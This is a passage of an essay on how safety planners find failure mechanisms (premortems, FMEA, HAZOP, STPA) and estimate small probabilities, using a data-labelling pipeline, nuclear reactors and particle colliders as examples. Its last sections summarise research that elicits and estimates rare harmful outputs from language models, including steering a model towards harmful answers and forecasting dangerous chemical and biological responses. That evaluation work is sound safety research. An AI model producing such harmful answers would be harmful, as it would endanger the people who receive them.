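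Other experiments by Buehler and colleagues suggest that optimistic forecasts leave out relevant past experience. Students who thought aloud while predicting mostly described how the coming work would go. They tended to explain earlier delays by external, temporary causes specific to that occasion. The optimism disappeared among students who were told to connect their relevant past experience with the new forecast. Observers who predicted someone else's finishing time made more use of the past and overestimated how long the work would take.

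A safety planner can borrow both remedies by asking "What went wrong on the last three projects like this one, and why would it not happen again?" instead of "What could go wrong?", and by having somebody outside the project answer it too. This is a modest extrapolation from predicting dates to finding mechanisms of failure.

But experience has gaps too. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) cites research from 1962 in which people living on flood plains treated the floods they had recently seen as an upper limit on what they could lose. Slovic and his colleagues also found that people judged homicide to be about as common a cause of death as stroke, which killed about 11 times as many. A list drawn from memory will probably contain too many recent and dramatic events and too few dull ones.

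### The premortem

Gary Klein's premortem changes both the question and how people answer it. In *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007), the session starts after the team has heard the plan, and goes as follows.

1. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
2. For a few minutes, everyone works alone and writes down every reason they can think of, especially the ones they would normally keep quiet about for fear of being impolitic.
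3. Each person reads out one reason, starting with the project manager, and the group keeps going round until it has recorded them all.
4. After the session, the project manager goes through the list looking for ways to strengthen the plan.

Klein's argument for the exercise is mainly social. He thinks projects fail partly because people who know about a weakness are reluctant to mention it during planning. Once the leader has declared the project dead, everyone's job is to find weaknesses. In one case, a team was preparing algorithms for military planners of air campaigns. A member who had sat silently through a long kickoff meeting said in the premortem that one algorithm would take hours to run on some of the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a much faster shortcut, which they had been reluctant to mention. In another case, an executive pointed out that a research project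 would have no time to prepare its business case before a corporate review. Nobody had brought up time limits during the 90-minute kickoff.

In both of Klein's stories, somebody in the room already knew about the problem. Getting that person to speak is worth a few minutes. But a safety planner also needs to find mechanisms that nobody in the room has noticed, and the stories don't show that a premortem finds them.

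### Does imagining failure produce a better list?

Klein supports the method with the claim that prospective hindsight, or imagining that an event has already occurred, raises people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". This overstates the result of a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. According to *The premortem*, a web chapter that reviews the research, people who imagined that the event had certainly happened gave about 30 per cent more reasons than people who considered that it might happen. The researchers did not assess how good the reasons were. Someone who would have listed ten reasons might therefore list thirteen, and the extra three could be wrong or trivial.

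It would be useful to know whether imagining a failure helps because the failure is certain or because it is in the past. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins credit certainty, together with the focus on failure, based on a 2010 experiment that *The premortem* also describes. They gave 178 university students a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 influenza outbreak and had each student evaluate it in one of five ways. Confidence in the plan fell about twice as much among students who imagined that it had failed as among those who listed pros and cons, or only cons. The experiment measured confidence, so it doesn't show that certainty also explains Mitchell's longer lists. A planner doesn't need to choose between the two, because imagining that "the plan has failed" makes the failure both certain and past.

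Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident, and they may become less confident without discovering anything useful. In the same experiment, confidence recovered most in the premortem group after the students wrote down solutions. That recovery is reassuring only if the solutions were good. Planners who rely on the surprise check have reason to be wary of it, because writing down a fix may make a failure feel more surprising whether or not the fix works.

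A smaller study has the same limitation. In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) asked 53 students to evaluate a university's plan for dealing with a security breach, which gave users five days to change their passwords. Students who imagined the plan failing lost more confidence in it than students who imagined it succeeding or did an unrelated task. In a second experiment, with 43 students, doing the premortem alone or in groups made no detectable difference. Keysor and colleagues conclude that the procedure improved idea generation, but they report results only for the students' confidence in the plan and understanding of it. They left analysis of the reasons and solutions for future studies.

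The best evidence about the lists themselves comes from an experiment by Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016), which *The premortem* describes in more detail. They divided 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem. Each team then had 45 minutes to find the risks in the same plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact. A panel of senior academics scored the risks for creativity and plausibility without knowing which method had produced them, and counted those with more than 70 points on both scales as quality risks. The premortem teams found significantly more quality risks and proposed better changes to the plan.

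The torpedo plan came from a real project, so the panel could also check for the problems that had surprised the original engineers. The premortem teams identified more of those too. Finding such problems is close to what a safety planner wants from a list, and the participants had relevant experience. But the study covered only one scenario and between 17 and 25 teams. If the brainstorming teams talked from the start, as such teams usually do, the premortem teams' advantage may have come partly from writing alone before talking. Keysor and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which brainstorming groups produced fewer unique ideas than people working individually.

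Premortems can also skew a list toward causes that planners can't control. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports three pre-registered studies and a pilot, with 2,345 participants in total, who predicted basketball playoffs or fantasy football results, set themselves health goals, or solved anagrams. Imagining failure lowered people's confidence, as in the other experiments. But it also made them more likely to name causes outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, especially compared with people who imagined success. It didn't affect whether they acted to improve their results.

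These were individuals judging their own prospects, and a sports forecaster may be right to blame luck. Even so, the finding raises a concern when combined with CFAR's explanation of why pre-hindsight works. CFAR guesses, in what it calls "irresponsibly cavalier" speculation, that humans evolved to be good at excuses because they needed to convince an angry chief that a disaster was not their fault. If people explain imagined failures the same way, they will often come up with explanations in which they did nothing wrong.

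A terrorist among the labellers is that kind of explanation because it describes an outside attack on a careful developer, whereas an intern's mistake or a rushed check reflects badly on the developer. A leader can correct for this by asking everyone to write at least half of their reasons about the team's own decisions, including the leader's. CFAR's instruction to consider internal as well as external factors is a less strict version of this.

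### What people fail to miss

People who review the list after a premortem will probably notice a silly entry, but an experiment about cars suggests that they are much less likely to notice a missing one.

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) used a fault tree, a diagram that starts from a failure and branches into its possible causes. The failure was a car that will not start, and the full tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, ignition, fuel system, other engine problems, and mischief) plus a seventh for all other problems. College students imagined 100 trips delayed by this failure and divided them among the branches. Two other groups did the same with trees that lacked three of the named branches. Their instructions warned them that the categories probably did not cover everything.

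If those students had noticed that branches were missing, they would have moved those branches' share of failures to "all other problems". In Slovic and colleagues' figures, students with the full tree assigned 7.8 per cent of failures to "other" and 39 per cent to the starting, ignition and mischief branches. Students whose tree lacked those three branches should therefore have assigned about 46.8 per cent to "other", but they assigned only about 16 per cent. They moved about 8 of the missing 39 percentage points, or a fifth, to "other" and spread the rest over the branches they could still see.

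In a second study, people with a reduced tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start. Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience did the original task almost as badly as the students. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later comparison of experts and laymen, people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, but they too failed to adjust completely for the missing branches.

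The 1978 experiment used the judgement of the people with the full tree as its standard, and they may have been wrong about cars. But the groups were answering the same question about the same cars, so their answers should have agreed. Similarly, a reviewer who reads the team's list first will tend to find it fairly complete, so reviewers should write their own lists before they see anyone else's. Adding an "other" line at the bottom does not solve the problem, because people will give it far too small a number.

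### Searching the system instead of the memory

Safety engineers work from a description of the system so that they rely less on memory. They ask the same questions about every component, so a boring one gets as much attention as an exciting one. Three of their methods are easiest to compare on a single example.

Here is the double-labelling scheme that would catch many of the terrorist's bad labels, in more detail. Two labellers independently mark each of a chatbot's answers as harmful or harmless. A program compares the marks, stores the label if they agree, and otherwise sends the answer to a reviewer, who decides. Every night the program copies the finished labels to the computers that train the model. A manager watches how often the labellers agree and can stop the nightly copy.

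In **failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA)**, the analyst lists each part of a system, the ways it could fail, and how each failure would affect the whole. For example, if one labeller gets tired and marks everything harmless, the number of disagreements rises sharply, and the overloaded reviewer may start approving answers without checking them. If the reviewer falls ill, disputed answers pile up, and the model trains only on easy cases. The entry "this labeller's marks are wrong" is more useful than a story about a terrorist, a bored intern or a broken keyboard, because it covers all three. The analyst must still ask about causes, because a terrorist, unlike a broken keyboard, will try to get past the check.

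FMEA examines one part at a time, so an analyst can easily overlook failures that need two faults together. It is also weak at finding failures in which nothing breaks. Suppose the written instructions tell the labellers to mark any politely worded answer as harmless. Both labellers follow them, so they agree that a polite answer explaining how to make a poison is harmless, and the program correctly stores that label. The analyst will catch this only if the instruction sheet is on the list of parts.

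**A hazard and operability study (HAZOP)** combines what is supposed to happen at each point in a process with a fixed set of guide words. For each combination, a team asks what it would mean, what could cause it and what would follow. The method comes from the chemical industry, where "more" might mean too much pressure in a pipe. Here are some of the guide words applied to the nightly copy of the labels.

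| Guide word | What might happen | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| No | The copy does not run | The model trains on old labels |
| More | One batch goes through twice | Those answers count double |
| Less | Only the labels that needed no review arrive | The hard cases disappear from training |
| Reverse | "Harmful" and "harmless" change places | The model learns to prefer harmful answers |
| As well as | Labels reserved for testing go along with the rest | The model trains on its own exam |
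| Late | Corrections arrive after training has begun | The model keeps the errors |

The guide words are useful because they are almost childishly simple. Few people would suggest in a meeting that the labels might arrive with their meanings swapped, but a team that has to discuss "reverse" will soon think of it. The team still needs enough knowledge to recognise which deviations are serious. Because it compares every deviation with the intended process, it can also miss a mistake in the intention itself, such as the instruction about politeness.

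**System-theoretic process analysis (STPA)**, developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson, looks for hazards in how a system is controlled. The analyst first lists the losses that matter, then draws a diagram showing who or what gives commands to each part of the system and what information comes back. For each command, the analyst asks whether it could be dangerous to withhold it, to give it, to give it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. Each dangerous case is called an unsafe control action, and the analyst then asks why a sensible controller might take it.

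In the labelling scheme, the manager's command is to stop the nightly copy. The manager might fail to give it when the labels are bad, because the two labellers agree 99 per cent of the time and everything looks fine. They agree that often because both are following the same faulty instructions. The analyst finds the politeness problem by asking what the manager can see, without assuming that anything has broken. The manager might also stop the copy on the night when it contains corrections to last week's errors, so that a cautious decision keeps bad labels in use. Or the manager might stop it correctly and fix the latest batch, but restart too soon, while older bad labels remain in the store.

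STPA suits failures that arise between people and machines that are all working as intended, and many of the odd scenarios in AI development look like that. But it is slow, and an analyst can ask the four questions only about commands that are in the diagram. If a contractor has a password that lets them edit the stored labels directly, and nobody has drawn the contractor, the questions won't reveal that access. FMEA has the same weakness with parts and HAZOP with processes. With these methods, the missing branch is a gap in the description of the system rather than in the list of failures. That is an improvement, because it is easier to check whether a diagram matches a real office, for example by going round and asking who has a password, than whether a list contains every disaster.

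A small team should hold the premortem first, before a diagram of the system influences people's ideas. A reasonable order after that is to draw the system, run an STPA on the few commands that matter most, use the guide words wherever data or materials move, and do the part-by-part analysis only for components whose failure would be serious.

### What no search will find

NASA had nearly eight years to prepare the Mars Observer, from its approval in October 1984 to its launch in September 1992, and still lost it in 1993, probably to a slow leak from a valve. Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* attributes the loss partly to NASA custom-building each probe for its mission, which gave each one new ways to fail.

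The systematic methods would have helped with part of the problem. Anybody doing an FMEA on the fuel system would list "valve leaks" early on. The next column, the effect of the leak, is harder to fill in, because the analyst would have had to follow the leak through eleven months of weightlessness to the moment when the engine restarted. An FMEA can therefore include the right component and fault but still miss the disaster. Yudkowsky doesn't say whether NASA had considered the leak, so we can't tell from this case which of these steps the engineers missed.

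His story of the Viking 1 lander makes guide words look more useful than they probably are. In 1982 engineers on Earth sent the lander new software to manage its ageing battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and they never regained contact. The HAZOP guide word "as well as" describes a change that does something in addition to what was intended, as this one did. But with hindsight almost any accident fits some guide word, and a team working forwards would have had to ask whether each update could also affect every other program on board.

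Sometimes people find an unlikely mechanism and then ignore it. Yudkowsky notes that before the German attack of 1940, some French war games had suggested that the Germans might be able to come through the Ardennes. The Germans did come that way, and France fell. It is therefore worth recording which mechanisms a team rejects and why, so that someone can later check whether the reasons still hold. A team won't think of every mechanism, so planners also have to rely on barriers that work whatever the cause.

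### How to tell that a list is thin

Two people working separately can roughly estimate how many mechanisms there are, including those neither has found. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, then counting the marked fish in a second catch. The same calculation works for failures. If one person lists *a* mechanisms, another lists *b*, and *c* appear on both lists, the estimated total is *a* × *b* ÷ *c*.

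Suppose each person lists 30 mechanisms and 10 are on both lists. The formula gives a total of 90. Together they have found 50, so about 40 are missing, and the planner should keep looking. If 25 of the 30 were on both lists, the estimated total would be 36, and they would have found 35 of them.

That second result should not be very reassuring, because the formula assumes that every mechanism is equally easy to think of, and unlikely mechanisms are probably harder. Suppose a project has 20 obvious mechanisms, each of which a careful person has a 90 per cent chance of listing, and 80 obscure ones, each with a 5 per cent chance. On average, each person would list 22 mechanisms, and about 16 would be on both lists. The formula would then give a total of about 30, and the two people would have found about 28. They would think they had nearly finished when more than 70 mechanisms were still missing,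 almost all of them the obscure kind that Murphyjitsu is meant to find.

A small overlap between two people's lists is good evidence that each leaves out many mechanisms, but a large overlap may only mean that both people thought of the obvious ones. The comparison also fails if the lists are not independent. Two engineers who trained together and read the same incident reports will tend to forget the same things, and two lists from the same language model are closer to a single list than to two independent ones. It is better to pair an engineer with somebody from security, or a premortem with an STPA, and to look mainly at the entries that appear on only one list.

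The content of a list can also show that the search was too narrow. If outsiders cause every failure, the people who wrote the list were probably making excuses. If every entry resembles something in last year's news, they were recalling past events instead of imagining new ones. If every entry involves something breaking, nobody has asked how the system could do harm while working as designed.

A stricter test uses the design of the torpedo experiment. The planner chooses an earlier project that failed in an unexpected way, gives the team the plan as it stood before the failure, and asks them to list mechanisms that could make it fail. The team must not already know what happened. If their list omits the actual mechanism, their list for the current project may also be incomplete.

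## How to estimate small probabilities

A planner who has listed a hundred failure mechanisms needs rough probabilities to act on the list. Two mechanisms may sound equally odd even if one has a 1 in 100 chance and the other 1 in a million, and removing the likelier one lowers the risk 10,000 times as much. The probabilities also help determine whether the exercise is worthwhile. A hundred mechanisms at 1 in 1,000 each add up to a risk of almost 10 per cent, while a hundred at 1 in 100,000 add up to 0.1 per cent.

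Insurers can price house fires because thousands of houses burn every year. Nobody has a similar record of terrorists on labelling teams, so planners must rely on judgement. People get almost no practice at judging chances below about 1 per cent. A weather forecaster who says "30 per cent" learns within a year or so whether it rains on about 30 per cent of such days. Someone who gives 100 unrelated dangers a chance of 1 in 1,000 each will probably see none of them happen. They would probably also see none if the true chance were 1 in 10,000, and would have a 37 per cent chance of seeing none if it were 1 in 100.

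Rough numbers are still better than none. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes this point by comparing AI with the space shuttle Challenger, where the engineers who warned against the launch also had no large statistical trials to draw on. Risk managers often have to get imprecise, contested probabilities from experts, and they can't avoid the decision by waiting, because doing nothing is one of the options.

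### Detail makes a danger seem likelier

In *Support Theory* (1994), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explain one common error in estimating probabilities. They argue that people judge descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. In their theory, the support for a hypothesis is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. A person weighs the support for hypothesis A, s(A), against the support for the alternative B, s(B), and the judged probability of A is s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B)).

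Suppose a planner's support for "someone sabotages the labels" is 10 and for "nobody does" is 90. The judged probability of sabotage is 10 ÷ 100, or 10 per cent. A colleague then splits sabotage into a terrorist, a disgruntled employee and a criminal gang. Each description brings its own evidence to mind, and the planner's support for the three is 6, 5 and 4, a total of 15. The judged probability rises to 15 ÷ 105, or about 14 per cent, although nobody has learned anything about the labelling team. Splitting up the alternative has the opposite effect. If the planner goes through the ways the labels could stay sound, and support for that side rises from 90 to 120, the original 10 per cent falls to under 8.

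The fault-tree experiment about a car that will not start fits this theory. When the tree left out three causes, students moved only a small part of those causes' share to the "other" category.

Support theory predicts that such answers will be inconsistent, but not which of them is wrong. In the car experiment, the students with the short tree probably guessed too low. A planner with a hundred vivid entries is more likely to guess too high. If the planner considers each entry alone and gives it 2 per cent, that implies an 87 per cent chance that at least one will happen (assuming that they are independent), and the planner may not believe the chance is nearly that high.

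Tversky and Koehler found that this inflation is smaller when people judge frequencies. It is therefore better to ask "In how many of 1,000 projects like this one would it happen?" than "How likely is it?"

Multiplying the probabilities of a story's steps is another way to avoid being swayed by its detail. To poison the labels, a terrorist must want to attack this project (say 1 in 100), get onto the team (1 in 20), get enough bad labels past the checks (1 in 10) and have the damage go unnoticed until the system is in use (1 in 10). The product is 1 in 200,000, much lower than one would guess from the story.

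But multiplication can easily give too low a figure. Each number should be the chance of that step given that all the earlier steps have happened. A terrorist who has managed to join the team is probably patient and well informed, so the last two chances may be closer to 1 in 2. The product is then 1 in 8,000, which is 25 times higher. The multiplication also covers only one route, and an attacker who can't join the team might bribe somebody already on it.

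### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes a further problem with very low estimates. When an expert calculates that a catastrophe has a one-in-a-billion probability, that figure assumes the expert's argument is sound, and the chance that the argument contains a mistake is usually far greater than one in a billion.

Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Either the argument is sound or it is flawed, so the catastrophe can happen in two ways that never overlap, and their probabilities add up:

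P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose an expert's argument puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening. The sound case contributes about one in a billion to the total probability, and the flawed case contributes 1 in 1,000 times 1 in 10,000, which is one in 10 million. The total is about 100 times the expert's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Refining the calculation until it gave one in a trillion would hardly change the total, but checking the argument and halving the chance of a flaw would cut the total almost in half.

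A 1 in 1,000 chance that the expert is wrong may be too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 per cent of the statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding and copying. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in roughly 1 to 2 per cent of cases, even though they know that a mistake can kill.

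Ord and colleagues distinguish three parts of an argument that can fail: the theory, the model that applies the theory to the case, and the calculation. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old failed in its theory, because physicists did not yet know about radioactive heating. A calculation failure caused the loss of a Mars probe in 1999, when one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric ones. If the chance of failure is 1 in 1,000 for the theory and 1 in 100 each for the model and the calculation, the argument has about a 2 per cent chance of being flawed.

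Their example of a failed model is Castle Bravo, the hydrogen bomb that the United States tested in the Pacific on 1 March 1954. The designers at Los Alamos expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons, but it reached 15. Fallout spread over parts of the Marshall Islands and contaminated a Japanese fishing boat so badly that one of the crew died. The designers understood the physics, but their model left out the reactions of the lithium-7 in the bomb, which turned out to supply most of the energy. More careful arithmetic with the same model would have given the same wrong range. The case doesn't test the formula directly, because the designers were forecasting the size of an explosion rather than a small probability. But it shows that skilled people can leave out something decisive even when they know how much depends on the answer.

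A flaw in a middling estimate could just as well mean that the true risk is lower as that it is higher. But when the stated figure is one in a billion, the true risk can't be much lower, so almost any other value will raise the average.

Ord and colleagues argue that independent arguments help a great deal. This answers another objection, that no amount of work could make a risk acceptably small because every argument might be flawed. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, both are flawed only one time in a million. In the example above, a second argument of this kind would bring the total down to about 1.1 in a billion. Physicists used a similar approach to assess whether the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, could create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. They argued that any such black hole would evaporate. If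 it did not, it would probably be unable to lose its electric charge, in which case natural collisions would already have produced dangerous ones. If that was also wrong, the long lives of dense stars showed that dangerous black holes do not form.

The hardest number to estimate is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what it should be for the LHC. They use 1 in 1,000 in their illustration, which gives a total about 1,000 times the stated figure instead of 100 times. Neither value comes from evidence. The formula therefore can't produce a reliable probability, but it can show when somebody is claiming too much. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist said in a talk that the probability of a black-hole disaster at the LHC was below 10⁻⁴⁰. To believe that figure, a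 listener would have to be almost as certain that the physicist had made no relevant mistake.

Finding a flaw in a safety argument doesn't always mean that the risk is greater than estimated. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American accelerator, had been running for five years when two researchers found a gap in its safety argument. The argument relied on the Earth and stars having survived similar natural collisions, but if they hadn't survived, nobody would have been around to observe it. After repairing the gap, the researchers put the risk below one in a trillion per year, lower than the bound of two in a billion in a key part of the original safety case.

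For most entries on a Murphyjitsu list, the correction matters less than these examples suggest. If the stated probability is 1 in 1,000, and the chances of a flaw and of a resulting catastrophe are the same as before, the total is still about 1 in 1,000. But a planner's quick guess is much less reliable than a physicist's paper. If the guess has a 1 in 5 chance of being badly wrong, and the true probability in that case is 1 in 100, the total is 0.28 per cent, almost three times the guess.

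### Predicted and actual reactor accidents

Nuclear power is one of the few fields where people have calculated small probabilities for decades and have an accident record to compare them with. The early figures were little more than opinion. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, experts polled in 1957 put the chance of a major accident at around one in a million per reactor per year, and the US Atomic Energy Commission admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure.

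Analysts now diagram the sequences of failures that could damage a reactor's core, estimate the frequency of each sequence from the failure rates of the parts involved, and add the results. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, collected recent estimates for 61 American reactors. The estimates ranged from about 1 core-damage accident in 250,000 years of operation to 1 in 10,000, with an average of about 1 in 20,000.

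Estimates from the worldwide accident record are much higher, between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 500. Thomas Cochran, for example, counted six accidents in 15,400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year), or about 1 in 2,600. That is eight times the average calculated for American plants.

Siu and colleagues reject the conclusion that the calculated figures are eight times too low. Dividing accidents by reactor-years treats all reactors as alike, but they differ in design, location and regulation, and operators have changed many of them in response to earlier accidents. The estimate of 1 in 500 also counts the three damaged reactors at Fukushima as three independent events, although a single tsunami caused all three.

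If every reactor in the world had matched the recent calculated average for American reactors, we would expect 0.77 accidents in 15,400 reactor-years. Cochran's list has four if Fukushima is counted once, and the chance of four or more at that rate is about 0.8 per cent. The American average is therefore a poor description of the world's reactors over that whole period, though Siu and colleagues don't claim otherwise. American light-water reactors, the type in commercial use there, have had one core-damage accident, at Three Mile Island, in about 3,840 reactor-years. The chance of at least one at the calculated rate is about 17 per cent, so this record is consistent with the calculations. It doesn't confirm them, because Siu and colleagues find it compatible with any rate from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,250 per reactor-year.

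Calculations for newer designs are even harder to check. WISE International's *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, a page from an anti-nuclear campaign group, quotes the physicist M. V. Ramana's criticism of manufacturers' claims of one core-damage accident in 1.6 million or 2 million years. He is right that about 15,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide give little direct support to such numbers. The formula from Ord and colleagues can be used to adjust them for possible errors in the calculation. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the 1 in 2 million figure leaves out something serious, and the true frequency would then be 1 in 10,000, a buyer should expect about 1 in 96,000, roughly 21 times the manufacturer's figure.

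Omissions seem to have been a bigger problem than wrong numbers for individual parts. Siu and colleagues report that the failure rates analysts used for components generally agreed with later operating experience. When early studies relied on experts to estimate how often accident sequences would start, the estimates turned out to be too high. But the first major American study gave only a cursory analysis of fire, and detailed fire models came after a serious fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975. Analysts added accidents during shutdown after a French study found that, under some conditions, these could be about as frequent as accidents at full power. Published uncertainty ranges still usually leave out whatever the analysts have not thought of.

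A safety planner should worry more about failure mechanisms that have no probability estimate than about whether a listed mechanism's probability is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000.

### Measuring rare behaviour in AI models

Developers of AI models can collect far more evidence than reactor designers can, because they can run the same model millions of times. Ordinary testing still misses rare behaviour. If a model gives a harmful answer once in a million queries, 10,000 tests have only a 1 per cent chance of revealing it. If users send a million queries a day, they will get one such answer a day on average.

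Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, asked five small language models 313 harmful questions, such as how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their banking details. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B chose the most likely word at each step, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of the questions. When the researchers let it vary its wording and collected 10,000 answers to each question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of them. An automated judge decided which answers were harmful.

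Collecting 10,000 answers to every question takes a lot of computation, so they used importance sampling, a standard way to estimate the probability of rare events. They made an unsafe version of the model by adding a fixed adjustment to its internal activity that pushed it towards harmful answers. They then sampled answers from the unsafe version and weighted each harmful one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. For example, a harmful answer with a probability of 1 in 100 under the unsafe version and 1 in 10,000 under the original gets a weight of 1/100. Harmless answers get a weight of zero, and the average weight over all the samples estimates how often the original model gives harmful answers.

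The method matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. It works well only if the unsafe version readily produces the same kinds of harmful answer as the original. Angell and colleagues also found that harmless rewording of a question could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the probability for another.

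#### When nobody can find an example

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of alignment, studies a harder version of the problem, in which the danger comes from rare inputs. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tests methods for estimating how often a random input would make a model choose a particular word or word fragment. Wu and Hilton ran each of three tiny models about 4.3 billion times on each type of input to find the true probabilities, and picked words and fragments with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They allowed each estimation method only about 65,000 runs.

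Importance sampling did best overall, but it has to find inputs that trigger the behaviour, and it may find none if the trigger is obscure enough. ARC is therefore also interested in methods that don't need such inputs, and these too beat plain sampling. One such method records the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, splits each record into two parts, and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,000 real records into more than 4 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of them that would produce the behaviour. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, just as the simplest sum over a Murphyjitsu list assumes that the ways to fail are independent.

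*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) used the same models and targets. For the rarest targets, importance sampling often found no trigger and returned an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton had dealt with zeros by adjusting the estimates using the true probabilities, which a developer would not have in practice. The recombination method avoided zeros but overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest targets.

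Parulekar and Liu propose a method that approaches the rare event in stages. It starts with typical internal activity, keeps the cases closest to producing the event, generates new cases near them, and repeats. If one case in ten survives each of nine stages, the estimate is one in a billion. The estimates were closer to the truth on average but more scattered. The staged method usually scored better when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, but recombination scored better when underestimates counted much more heavily. A planner guarding against catastrophe has reason to prefer a method that errs on the high side, and a search that finds nothing does not justify an estimate of zero.

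This work is at an early stage. The targets in both studies were single words or word fragments, and the models had at most four layers. A further ARC project, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), calculates the answer from the network's structure, without sampling. It is much more efficient than sampling, but only for simple, untrained networks.

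#### Extrapolating from a test to a launch

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small test to predict what will happen at a much larger scale. For each test query, they estimate the probability that it produces the unwanted behaviour, even if that probability is tiny. They then measure how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries, and extend the trend.

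Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a 10⁻⁶ probability of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4, with ten times as many queries. Jones and colleagues assume that it will shrink by another third with each further tenfold increase, to −2.67 at 10,000 queries and −1.78 at 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 queries should then produce the behaviour about once in 60 tries. In practice, they fit the trend to the ten riskiest queries in the test.

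The researchers tested this method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual risk 86 per cent of the time. Over a wider range of test sizes and models, forecasts were within a factor of ten 72 per cent of the time and too low in 34 per cent of cases. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the queries instead of the riskiest ten, gave forecasts that were too low in 72 per cent of cases.

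The forecasts extended at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test, far short of the billions of queries that popular systems receive. They also assume that users will send the same kinds of query after the launch as in the test. This assumption is weakest in the most dangerous cases, because attackers adapt and ordinary users find new uses. All these methods also require somebody to name the behaviour first, so they can estimate the probability of a mechanism already on the list but can't identify new ones.

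### Putting numbers on the list

Most entries will concern people and procedures, which nobody can test a million times. A small team can get usable estimates for these in an afternoon.

1. Agree on what counts as failure and over what period. For the labelling scheme, it might be that a model goes into use within the next year after training on seriously wrong labels.
2. Before discussing the entries, have each person write down the chance of failure from any cause. This gives a figure that the detail of the list has not inflated.
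3. Put each entry in a band a factor of ten wide, such as 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. Don't go below 1 in 10,000 without a record, a test or a strong argument, because the chance that the estimator has misunderstood something is probably larger than that.
4. Have at least three people do this separately, including one from outside the project, and write a reason beside each band. Ord and colleagues suggest that one group should try to show that the danger is real while another makes a neutral assessment, and that the two should then criticise each other's work.
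5. Where people differ by more than one band, ask what each of them knows that the others don't. If they still disagree, average the probabilities themselves. Estimates of 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 average to about 1 in 270. This is the same reasoning as in the formula for flawed arguments, since any of the three people might be the one who is right.
6. Add a separate line for "not on the list", and base it on past surprises. If six of the last ten serious failures on similar projects were on nobody's list, this line should be one and a half times the total for the listed mechanisms.

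Here is an invented result for the labelling scheme, using a figure near the middle of each band.

| Mechanism | Band | Working figure |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty written instructions | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 3% |
| Software swaps the labels | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% |
| Disgruntled employee | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% |
| Terrorist on the team | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 0.03% |
| Not on the list | From past surprises | 5.4% |
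| Total | | About 9% |

If the team's first overall guess was 3 per cent, it was too low to fit the 3.6 per cent total for the listed mechanisms. The members may have forgotten about surprises when they made that guess, or the written instructions may seem more dangerous than they are because someone described them so well. The two largest lines deserve the team's attention, since they make up most of the total. The terrorist estimate doesn't need more work, because a tenfold error there would raise the total for the listed mechanisms only to 3.9 per cent.

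The team can check its estimates against smaller failures, as Ord and colleagues recommend, because it can't wait for a disaster to test them. Suppose the reasoning behind the table implies that about two batches of labels a year will contain a serious error that somebody catches in time. If the team finds ten such batches in the first six months, its estimates for the errors that nobody catches are probably too low as well.

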